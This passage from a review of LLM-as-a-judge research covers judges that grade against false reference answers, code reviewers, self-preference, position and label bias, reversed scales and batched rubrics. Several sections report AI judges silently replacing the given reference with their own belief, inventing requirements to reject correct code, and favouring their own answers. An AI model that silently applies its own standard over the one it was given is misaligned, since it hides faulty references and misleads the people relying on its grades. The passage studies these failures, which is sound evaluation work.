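| Joyce John II | Buffon | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |
| Joyce John II | Joyce John II | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |

All the rules give the right grades in the first two rows, so a test with only true references can't tell them apart. Lee and colleagues therefore compare accuracy on the first two rows with accuracy on the last two:

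gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that used only its own knowledge would have a gap of 100 points. The gap would be 50 points for a judge that required both a match and truth, or for one that accepted either.

The false references came from several kinds of swap:

- Random swap: another answer from the same dataset and of the same type, such as a person for a person. One reference gave the University of California 126 campuses instead of 10.
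- Plausible swap: a wrong answer that someone might believe, written by GPT-5, such as the German goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The researchers kept only those that all thirteen judges had rejected as false.
- Evaluator-knowledge swap: the judge's own answer, on questions where it had disagreed with the original reference.

The questions came from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (people and things of varying fame), SciQ (school science) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). About 1,000 came from each of the first three and 452 from FreshQA. The judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models.

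The largest losses came from random swaps on SciQ. The last two columns show how often the judge was right about each kind of candidate when the reference was false.

| Judge | Original references | Swapped references | True answer, should fail | False answer matching the reference, should pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 81.2% | 32.1% |
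| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 23.1% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 91.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3% | 58.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |

The last two columns show a definite pattern in GPT-4o's grading, although its 49.8% looks like guessing. It failed most true answers, presumably because they didn't match the reference, and it also failed most of the false answers that did match. Lee and colleagues describe judges as disregarding the reference, but GPT-4o used it and also required the answer to be true. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to grading from its own knowledge, and the small thinking model passed nearly any answer that was true or matched the reference. So on a benchmark with some bad references, a judge like GPT-4o will be too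 harsh, and one like the small thinking model will be too generous.

### Does a more capable judge do better?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as capacity increases and is a fundamental limitation of current judges. They have fairly good evidence that increasing size alone doesn't solve it. The loss on SciQ rises from 42.3 points for Qwen-2.5-7B to 57.6 for the 72B version. In the Llama-3.1 family it falls, but only from 48.0 points at 8B to 41.1 at 70B.

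The results look quite different for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These include GPT-5 and the "thinking" versions of Qwen-3. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, with either random or plausible swaps. With random swaps, the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ and 3.8 on FreshQA, while the ordinary version lost 49.3 and 28.4. Size also seems to help reasoning models. The 4B thinking model lost 40.0 points on SciQ, and it lost more than the 30B thinking model on all four datasets.

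The claim that capacity doesn't help holds for ordinary models but looks wrong for reasoning models. It's less clear that reasoning causes this difference, because the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen-3 are separate releases with different training, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways. Asking GPT-4o to reason before grading made it worse on SciQ, so writing out some steps isn't enough.

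Some evidence suggests that newer models still have this problem. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer questions from a passage alone and ignore their own beliefs. GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its beliefs than when the passage agreed with them, the largest drop among six models. The paper suggests that stronger models may be more biased as judges, but it tested GPT-5.2 only on answering questions. GPT-5 was almost perfect at checking whether two answers match, which is a simpler task than answering from an implausible passage.

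### Which beliefs override the reference

Judges often don't override a reference just because they disbelieve it. All thirteen judges had rejected the plausible false answers, yet they mostly had little trouble using them as references for grading. On NQ-Open, Llama-3.3-70B lost 33.4 points with random swaps and 3.5 with plausible ones, while GPT-4o lost 37.3 and 13.0.

When the answer was a person, Lee and colleagues replaced it with either one of PopQA's 50 most-viewed people on Wikipedia or one of its 50 least-viewed, and the famous names produced larger gaps. A model's training data includes enough about Dwayne Johnson to contradict the claim that he played the Elephant Man, but little that would rule out an obscure person. Gaps were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. This last result is reassuring, because the most common reason for a reference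 to contradict what a model learned is that the world has changed since its training.

With the evaluator-knowledge swap, the gap on NQ-Open nearly disappeared. In one example, the question asks for the word that means separation of church and state, and GPT-4o's own answer, "secularism", replaced the original reference, "separationism". Lee and colleagues infer that judges can compare answers with a reference when it doesn't contradict their own knowledge, and that the failures elsewhere therefore come from this conflict rather than from trouble following the instructions.

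That inference seems right, but the result doesn't suggest that the judge always favors its own belief. On these questions, the original reference contradicted the judge's answer, so a judge that always put its own belief first should have done badly with the original references and well with the swapped ones, producing a large negative gap. Instead, its accuracy was nearly the same with both. Most likely, the judge had only been guessing and gave up its guess as soon as it saw a sensible alternative. This kind of prior bias seems to require a firm belief, which would also explain the results for famous names and unchanging facts.

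### Prompts that try to stop it

The judges used a grading prompt OpenAI wrote for its SimpleQA benchmark. It includes instructions for comparing an answer with a reference, but none for handling a reference that looks false. Lee and colleagues tried four changes, all on GPT-4o. The table shows the gap in points on two of the datasets.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
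|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reasons before grading | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasons several times, majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The plain instruction warned the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it not to override the reference. This helped in every case, but never enough. Reasoning nearly closed the gap for plausible swaps on PopQA but widened it for random swaps on SciQ. GPT-4o could not have produced a 66-point gap just by requiring answers to be true and match the reference. It must also have accepted at least 32% of the true answers that contradicted the reference, compared with about 15% under the standard prompt.

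Lee and colleagues read fifty of the cases in which reasoning had changed a correct grade to an incorrect one. In one, the question was who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference answer was "Bing Russell". GPT-4o noted that the reference was incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer, and failed the candidate that matched the reference. In all fifty cases, the judge overrode the reference in the same way. Because the sample included only cases that had gone wrong, it explains those failures but doesn't show how common overrides are.

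A question-answering test suggests that instructions may have more effect on reasoning models. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models passages that contained a planted false answer. One prompt told the model to settle any conflict with the answer it believed. Another told it to check the passage, then either answer from it or abstain. For events before the models' training cutoffs, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the planted answers under the first prompt and 74.8% under the second. For o4-mini, the share rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. So these models respond to being told which source takes priority, even when that makes their answers worse. The second prompt also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model abstained.

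### Rejecting code that meets its requirements

A judge can also add to the standard it was given. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement. They used more than 700 tasks from the standard collections HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one, and the models couldn't run either.

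With a plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs. It rejected 58.5% when the prompt also asked for an explanation, and 73.2% when the prompt asked for a fix as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five models, rejected 26.2%, 34.1% and 36.0%. The longer prompts did make GPT-4o stricter with buggy code, but it had little room to improve because it accepted only 2.4% of the buggy programs with the yes-or-no question.

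These prompts asked for the verdict first, so GPT-4o hadn't yet written any explanation when it rejected the code. The request itself seems to have made GPT-4o harsher, perhaps because asking for a fix suggests that something is broken.

Prior bias may explain only some of these errors. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrongly rejecting a program. In 14.1%, the reviewer had invented a requirement, which is the clearest case of a judge applying its own standard. In 48.2%, it claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Many of those claims are probably just mistakes about the code. Jin and Chen acknowledge that some of the rejections may be defensible, because a requirement in plain English can have several readings and the program labelled correct follows only one of them. This ambiguity could explain part of the result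 on MBPP, where Claude rejected 58.5% of the correct programs even with the plain question.

Running the code reduced the errors. A filter overturned a rejection if the original program and the reviewer's proposed fix both passed the tests and behaved alike on further inputs. Averaged over the five models, wrong rejections on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, and acceptance of buggy programs rose only slightly for most models. Most rubrics have nothing like a test suite to check a verdict against, so this remedy won't carry over to essays or medical advice.

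A judge's preferences can also persist when it is given a rubric. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including some they had written. With a rubric of five criteria, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions closer to first than other judges placed them. Without the rubric, the difference was 1.26, so the criteria barely reduced the judges' preference for their own answers.

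### When judges were too lenient

Older judges often erred in the opposite direction. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had models grade trivia answers against references and compared the grades with people's. They modeled each judge with two numbers. P_c is the probability that it applies the standard correctly, and P₊ is the probability that it says "correct" the rest of the time. Then

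Pr(passes a right answer) = P_c + (1 − P_c)·P₊

Pr(passes a wrong answer) = (1 − P_c)·P₊

Subtracting the second line from the first gives P_c, and the second line then gives P₊. A P₊ above 0.5 means the judge tends to pass answers when it isn't applying the standard.

Llama-2-70B had a P_c of 0.66 and a P₊ of 0.99, so it passed about a third of the wrong answers and failed almost none of the right ones. GPT-4 had a P_c of 0.87 and a P₊ of 0.69, so it passed 9% of wrong answers and failed 4% of right ones. JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, was harsh, with a P₊ of only 0.19. Some judges even failed answers that repeated a reference word for word. All of these models are obsolete as judges, and leniency in 2024 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But together with the code reviewer results, these results suggest that LLM judges were never lenient across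 the board. A judge's default depends on the model, the task and the prompt.

### Should a judge obey a wrong reference?

Sun and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4o was supposed to check only whether an answer agreed with a reference answer. The question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "yes". The answer under review agreed, but also recommended sandpaper for the decayed part of the tooth and a few drops of motor oil. GPT-4o failed it as dangerous. Sun and colleagues count this as an error, though many people would think GPT-4o's decision was sensible.

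References are often at fault, too. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges grading 624 answers using only references passed 5 they should have failed and failed 66 they should have passed, mostly because the references were incomplete. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash found one error, in which the judge ignored the reference and passed an answer that sensibly addressed another reading of an ambiguous question. If most overrides in ordinary use are like that one, a judge that refuses to grade Joyce John II as a goalkeeper has a habit that is useful outside such artificial situations.

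A judge can also rely too much on a reference. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a judge that looked for false statements in summaries. Given a good reference summary instead of the original article, the judge marked correct sentences as false and scored 0.552, compared with 0.565 when given neither text. A good summary leaves out most of the article, so a fact missing from it isn't necessarily false. On another dataset, though, a reference answer worked better than the background information it replaced (0.919 against 0.852).

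Lee and colleagues answer the objection by saying that the judge's job is to grade against the reference it was given, whatever it believes. There is also a practical reason not to override the reference, since doing so improves the score only when the judge is right, and nobody can tell from the score when that was. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges wrote their own answers first and used them as the reference. They became worse at grading the questions they had got wrong themselves, because they could penalize correct answers for disagreeing with their mistake. A silent override has the same risk, and it also hides a faulty reference from the people who could correct it.

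A judge can also override a false reference openly, rather than obey it or silently replace it. In a case from *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a test of memory in long conversations, the reference gave the wrong day of the week. Two human graders marked the answer wrong. The LLM judge passed it, explaining that the day in the dialogue was Saturday and that the reference was inconsistent. This explanation gave readers enough information to correct the reference.

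The SimpleQA prompt asks for a single letter representing one of three grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted), so the judge can't report that a reference seems false. GPT-4o clearly recognized the problem with Bing Russell, but it would have given the same final grade of "incorrect" if the candidate had failed to match the reference. A better prompt would ask for the grade against the reference as supplied and, separately, whether the reference seems false. The judge would then grade the toothache answer as correct, and a person would also see a warning about the motor oil.

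## Do the order and numbering of a rubric change the verdict?

Listing a rubric's score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 5 changes none of its requirements, so it tests whether the verdict stays the same when only the order changes. A false reference, by contrast, contains an error the judge could detect.

Researchers use "position bias" to describe a verdict that may depend on which of two answers comes first, on the order of the criteria or score descriptions in the rubric, or on where the rubric appears in the prompt. A judge can have one of these biases without the others. The numbers attached to the scores can also affect the verdict, even when the order and position of everything stay the same.

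### How often verdicts change by themselves

The baseline for all these tests is how often a judge disagrees with itself when it grades the same item again. In *ListQA* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B graded the same 9,045 items five times for each of three models. Between 86% and 90% of the items got the same score every time. Each model's average score moved by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the average can stay nearly constant while many individual scores change.

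Much of this variation comes from the temperature setting. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats to a temperature of 0.7, depending on the judge. But setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. In the scale-reversal experiment described below, seven judges ran at temperature 0, and their agreement with themselves ranged from 64% to 98%.

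A judge can give consistent verdicts across repeated runs and still be badly biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and found that the two with the strongest position effects, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, both had repeat reliability above 0.95.

### The order of the answers

Norman and colleagues showed each judge pairs of chat answers from MT-Bench in both orders and measured

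position bias = | Pr(the answer in first place wins) − 0.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.038. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, which means one of the two positions won about 58% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125 and Qwen 3 8B 0.192.

This is a net figure, so a judge that wrongly favored the first answer in some pairs and the second in equally many would score zero. *FiRE* (2026), which tests judges on translations, counts the changed verdicts instead. For English to Chinese, swapping the order of the two translations changed about a third of the verdicts on faithfulness, fluency and style, averaged over the judges. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally changed their verdicts less often.

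The bias also depends on the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias score of 0.041 on the chat answers in MT-Bench. But on the news summaries in SummEval, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs in which the order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose the second summary in 794 of them and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and a much weaker preference for the second summary. Evidently, you can't tell much about a judge's position bias on summaries by testing it on chat answers.

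There is a further complication. Most tests call the first answer A and the second B, so swapping the answers also swaps their labels. If the verdict changes, the judge may have preferred a place or a letter. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, separated the two by running all four combinations. Let p₀ be the probability that the model chooses a given text when it comes first and is called A. Let p_L be the probability after exchanging only the labels, p_P after exchanging only the places, and p_LP after exchanging both. Then

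preference for first place = (p₀ + p_L − p_P − p_LP) / 2

preference for label B = (p_L + p_LP − p₀ − p_P) / 2

An ordinary swap compares only p₀ with p_LP, and subtracting the second line from the first gives exactly p₀ − p_LP. The apparent preference for first place is therefore the actual preference for first place minus the preference for B. The last column of this table, in percentage points, follows from the two before it.

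| Model and task | Preference for first place | Preference for label B | What an ordinary swap would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clef Flash, humor | 0.0 | −8.6 | +8.6 |
| Clef Flash, summaries | 0.0 | +8.2 | −8.2 |
| Jev, helpfulness | −2.3 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Jev, summaries | −6.1 | −0.5 | −5.6 |

An ordinary swap would suggest that Clef Flash is biased toward the first joke and the second summary, when its bias comes only from the letters and not from position. Jev's two real biases on helpfulness would nearly cancel out. These are typed decision models, which return a choice and its probability without writing any text, so the sizes of these biases may not carry over to ordinary LLM judges. The confusion of position with label does carry over, and it affects Uyar's biography test, for example, where the first biography was always A.

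### The order inside the rubric

Even when a judge scores a single answer, with no second answer to compare, the position of each score description in the rubric may affect which score the judge chooses. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that choosing a score from a list of five descriptions resembles answering a multiple-choice question.

The study tested six open models as judges of stories, summaries and chat answers. Each model scored every text ten times, with the score descriptions in a different order each time: five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and five of 5-4-3-2-1. Each score therefore appeared in each position exactly twice. If a judge matches a text to the same description every time, it will choose each position 20% of the time, whatever score the text deserves.

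No single ordering of a rubric's descriptions is safe for every judge. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

The order of the criteria had an effect too. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion up or down the list significantly changed its scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst place ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest single gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. The judges wrote their scores in the order of the list, without explanations, so each score after the first may have been influenced by the ones already written. Separate calls,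 as in *Autorubric*, would prevent that. (*LPG* (2026) applies a similar test to monitors by shuffling the rules of a policy.)

Xu and colleagues also ranked four answers to each prompt, once with the usual order of score descriptions and once with scores averaged over the ten orders. The two rankings had different top answers for 15% to 41% of prompts. These figures probably overstate the effect of order, because the usual order produces mostly whole-number scores, which often tie, while averaging can give two answers scores such as 4.1 and 4.3. In some cases, the top answer may have changed only because averaging broke a tie. That would also explain why the top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no net bias.

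Asking the judge to ignore the order of the options left the bias 99% as large as before. Writing the descriptions as prose instead of a list increased the bias by about a fifth, while two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by a third. Averaging the scores over different orders worked best. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, and random orders did as well as balanced ones. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8% of that improvement, because at temperature 0 the judge mostly repeated the same score.

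### Letters and Roman numerals

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the order of the score descriptions and replaced the scores 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or the Roman numerals i to v. The table shows how many scores changed on BiGGen-Bench, a collection of 2,780 responses in which each task has its own rubric.

| Judge | Listed from 5 to 1 | Letters | Roman numerals |
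|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 30.5% | 33.0% |

These rates include repeat disagreement, which the study doesn't subtract. In the scale-reversal experiment, repeat disagreement on BiGGen-Bench responses was 5.8% for gpt-4o-mini and 19.2% for gpt-5-mini. If GPT-4o's rate is close to gpt-4o-mini's, most of its 16.5% is a real effect of the numerals, but if it is close to gpt-5-mini's, there may be no effect.

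Agreement with human graders does not reveal these changes. Listing the scores from 5 to 1 changed nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's verdicts on BiGGen-Bench, yet its rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.567 to 0.584. Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats partly because of such gains. That seems premature, since the same reordering lowered GPT-4o's correlation with the benchmark scores on MT-Bench from 0.758 to 0.748.

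The score attached to a reference answer affected verdicts more. When the prompt included a sample answer labeled with a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give the response under review a similar score. A sample labeled 5 changed more of GPT-4o's verdicts (45.5%) than the new symbols did, but it also made them more accurate. A sample answer adds information about the standard, so a judge that changes its verdict when given one isn't violating invariance.

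### Where the rubric stands in the prompt

Chatbots usually receive a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, followed by the user's message. A rubric can go in either, and it can come before or after the text to be judged. There is little research on these choices, and the best of it concerns tasks other than judging.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models the same 160 rules for writing an essay, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Moving the rules to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7. For Sonnet 5, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In *MGAL* (2026), models filled gaps in long documents better when the instructions were closer to the gap. A judge reading a long report may likewise have trouble following a rubric at the far end of the prompt. But writing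 to 160 rules is a different task from checking whether a text meets one, so these figures justify testing rubric placement for a particular judge but don't show which placement is best.

### Turning the scale upside down

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim and colleagues left the criteria alone and reversed the numbers, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". Software then converted the reversed scores back:

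converted score = (lowest score + highest score) − reversed score

Subtracting a reversed score from 6 converts it to the standard five-point scale. A judge that rates a summary as excellent should give it 5 on the standard scale and 1 on the reversed one, which converts to 5. If it gives 2 on the reversed scale, the converted score is 4 and the two verdicts disagree.

Each judge scored every response three times: twice on the standard scale and once on the reversed scale. From these scores come

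repeat agreement = share of responses with the same score on both standard runs

reversal agreement = share with the same score on the first standard run and, after conversion, on the reversed run

deficit = repeat agreement − reversal agreement

Subtracting reversal agreement from repeat agreement shows that Gemma-4-31B was much more sensitive to the numbering than gpt-5.4 on SummEval. Their reversal agreement was similar, at 0.808 for Gemma and 0.819 for gpt-5.4. But Gemma's repeat agreement was 0.977, a deficit of 0.169, so it reproduced its scores almost perfectly until the scale was reversed. The repeat agreement of gpt-5.4 was only 0.862, a deficit of about 0.042, so most of its disagreement would have occurred without the reversal.

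The experiment covered seven judges and five benchmarks, which makes 35 pairs. The deficits were as follows.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
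| gpt-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

Thirty of the 35 deficits exceed 0.02, which Kim and colleagues treat as the smallest difference of practical interest. For 25 of those, the 95% confidence interval also lies entirely above zero. The MT-Bench column isn't comparable with the rest, because MT-Bench uses a ten-point scale, and exact agreement is harder with more scores to choose from. The results for the three GPT models accessed through an API are less certain than those for the open models. The true deficit of gpt-5-mini on BiGGen-Bench, for example, could plausibly be as high as 0.100.

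The baseline depends on the scale. In a separate check on part of SummEval, gpt-4o-mini gave the same verdict 90.2% of the time when rerun with the standard scale and 86.6% of the time with the reversed one. Using the average of the two as the baseline lowers its deficit on that sample from 25.2 to 23.4 percentage points. The judge's slightly lower consistency on the reversed scale therefore explains little of the deficit.

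### Does a deficit mean that the judge ignored the rubric?

Kim and colleagues describe the deficits as violations of "semantic faithfulness", their name for this kind of invariance. The deficits fit that definition, but they don't show that the judges neglected the criteria. Nearly every rating scale in a model's training data treats higher as better, so a judge might assess a summary correctly and then write down the wrong number, as a person might on a form where 1 means "very satisfied".

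Exact agreement can't separate a slip of this kind from a change of opinion. Suppose a judge simply forgets that the scale is reversed. It gives an excellent summary a 5, which converts to 1, an error of four points. A mediocre summary gets a 3, which converts to 3, so the mistake is invisible. Now suppose the judge remembers the direction but is slightly harsher on the unfamiliar scale, and gives the excellent summary a 2, which converts to 4. The deficit counts both errors equally. (In *JudgeSense* (2026), which reworded judge prompts, most of the changes on a five-point scale were of a single point.)

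A judge may also favor certain scores regardless of the text it is grading. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) treats this preference as a bias that developers can estimate by asking the model for random numbers. A judge that favors 4 would look mildly generous on the standard scale and severe on the reversed one.

The accuracy of the reversed scores helps narrow this down. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues average two scores from each of the four open judges in three ways: two standard runs, two reversed runs, or one of each. On RewardBench, where the judge should score the better of two responses higher, Gemma-4-31B's mixed average was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than its standard average and 0.19 points more accurate than its reversed average. The reversed average was therefore about 2.65 points more accurate than the standard one,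 even though Gemma had the largest deficit on that benchmark. On SummEval, Gemma's rank correlation with human ratings was less than 0.01 lower on the reversed scale.

A judge that often scored in the wrong direction would have done far worse. Gemma seems to have applied both the criteria and the reversal, but with different cutoffs between scores for the two versions of the scale. The RewardBench prompt described only the ends of the scale, "very poor" and "excellent", which left the meaning of a 2 or a 4 up to the judge. It is therefore hard to call either set of cutoffs a failure to follow the rubric.

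This comparison doesn't include gpt-4o-mini, which had the largest deficits on three of the five benchmarks and may well have confused the direction of the scale at times. The judges had to write their reasoning before each score, so one could look for very positive assessments that end in a 5 on the reversed scale. An even simpler test would have the judge answer "excellent" or "poor" and use software to convert the words to scores.

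The deficits also vary by criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency (agreement with the source article) and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that judges are steadier when they can check a text against something outside it, but there are exceptions, such as gpt-5.4, which did worst on consistency. Another possible explanation is that most summaries are faithful to the article and clearly deserve the top score, so a small shift in the judge's standards wouldn't change many verdicts.

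How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. On BiGGen-Bench, five of the seven judges ranked the four systems identically on both scales, though gpt-4o-mini's ranking changed considerably. Agrawal and Mamidi, who included a reversed scale in their tests of rating formats, also report that the format shifts the scores but often preserves the rankings. The shift may not matter much to someone who only wants to know which system is best. But if every answer needs a 4 to pass, an answer whose score drops from 4 to 3 now fails.

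### Averaging over both directions

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues average the standard score with the converted reversed score. Compared with a single standard run, this improved agreement with human ratings for 13 of the 14 judge-benchmark pairs on SummEval and BiGGen-Bench. The largest gain in correlation was 0.040, and the one loss was 0.002. On the benchmarks where one response is known to be better, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases and fell in two.

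However, averaging any two scores tends to reduce noise, and the resulting half points break ties. The mixed average loses most of its advantage in the fairer comparison, which is with the average of two runs in the same direction. The mixed average did not clearly beat both two standard runs and two reversed runs in any of the 20 pairs tested. Gemma's gain on RewardBench came almost entirely from including the reversed scale, which happened to work better for that model.

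Averaging the scores from both directions removes the arbitrary choice of whether 1 or 5 is the top score, but it corrects only some kinds of error. If a judge adds half a point to every number it writes, an answer that deserves a 4 gets 4.5 on the standard scale. On the reversed scale, the same answer deserves a 2 and gets 2.5, which converts to 3.5, so the average is 4. If a judge instead avoids the ends of the scale, an answer that deserves a 5 gets a 4 on the standard scale and a 2 on the reversed one. The 2 converts to a 4, so the two scores agree, but their average is still a point too low.

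## What happens as rubrics and the material to be judged grow longer?

Moving a criterion up or down a rubric can change its score, and so can adding other criteria around it. Long rubrics and long material pose different problems, and a judge could handle one well and the other badly. Applying fifty rules to one paragraph requires considering every rule, while applying one rule to a coding agent's 50,000-token record requires finding the evidence.

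### One criterion at a time

Judges make many mistakes on difficult cases even when they check a short answer against a single criterion. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 items, each with an instruction, a model's response and one criterion, such as a length limit or a persona the response must maintain. The judge decides whether the response meets the criterion.

Models produced the labels in stages. Four judges first marked each response against its whole checklist, and the researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The four then marked the disputed criteria one at a time. The items on which they now agreed became an Easy set of 2,034. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' explanations, and the items on which those two agreed became a Hard set of 1,452.

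On the Easy set, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on met and unmet criteria) ranged from 63.8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 89.9% for Qwen3-235B. On the Hard set, o3 scored 84.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and GPT-5.1 72.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 56%, not far above guessing.

First place for o3 means little because o3 helped set the labels. People who labeled a sample of 160 items agreed with only 85.0% of the labels, so even a judge that made no mistakes might score about 85%. The researchers kept only criteria that had caused disagreement, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 56% doesn't measure its accuracy on an ordinary rubric.

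RuVerBench, a collection by Peng and colleagues, represents ordinary criteria better. It has 2,458 criteria, 1,615 for research reports and 843 for coding work. Two groups of people independently labeled all of them, agreed on 90.4%, and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The best judges came close to the human annotators, and Llama-3.1-8B was the worst on both kinds of work. But a judge with a good overall score can still do much worse on some types of criteria. On reports, GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on format but 86.4% on logic. On coding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on planning but 72.1% on the use of tools.

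### What it costs to check criteria together

Putting all the criteria in one prompt takes less compute than checking them separately, because the judge doesn't have to reread the whole response for each one. In *RubricEval*, however, it lowered GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy from 82.2% to 70.4%, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 77.4% to 69.9%. Both judges wrote an explanation before each verdict. Without explanations, they did worse in both formats, and the gaps between the formats were about the same.

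The way items were selected probably exaggerates the disadvantage of marking whole checklists. A criterion entered the Easy set only if the four judges disagreed about it when marking whole checklists and then agreed when marking it alone, and their agreed answer became the label. This guarantees that at least one of the four was wrong in the first format and none was wrong in the second, so any judge that resembles those four will look better with separate calls.

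*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison without that selection, using four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each model's verdicts matched at least 98% of the time when it repeated the same evaluation. But 11.3% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts and 26.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's changed when the models marked up to ten HealthBench criteria in one call instead of one per call.

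Qwen3-32B gave fully matching verdicts for only 36% of the conversations, a result the paper emphasizes. This rate can be low even when each verdict usually stays the same. If each of ten verdicts independently has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten will do so only 0.887¹⁰ = 30% of the time.

A judge's scores move more when a call contains more criteria. On ResearchQA, a set of science questions whose criteria are scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores moved by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria in the call and 0.36 with eight. Criteria copied from unrelated conversations also changed the scores, although a judge should ignore them.

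Some of these changes made the judge harsher and others made it more generous. In one example, when Qwen3-14B scored a short answer on three criteria together instead of separately, the comprehension score rose from 3 to 4 and the factuality score fell from 3 to 2. Separate verdicts aren't always more trustworthy. Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts on HealthBench agreed with GPT-4.1's 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.9% for its separate verdicts. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that related criteria can supply useful context.

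Peng and colleagues checked against human labels and found that how much batching hurts accuracy depends heavily on the material. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, compared with one criterion per call.

| Judge | Reports, four per call | Coding, two per call | Coding, four per call | Coding, five per call |
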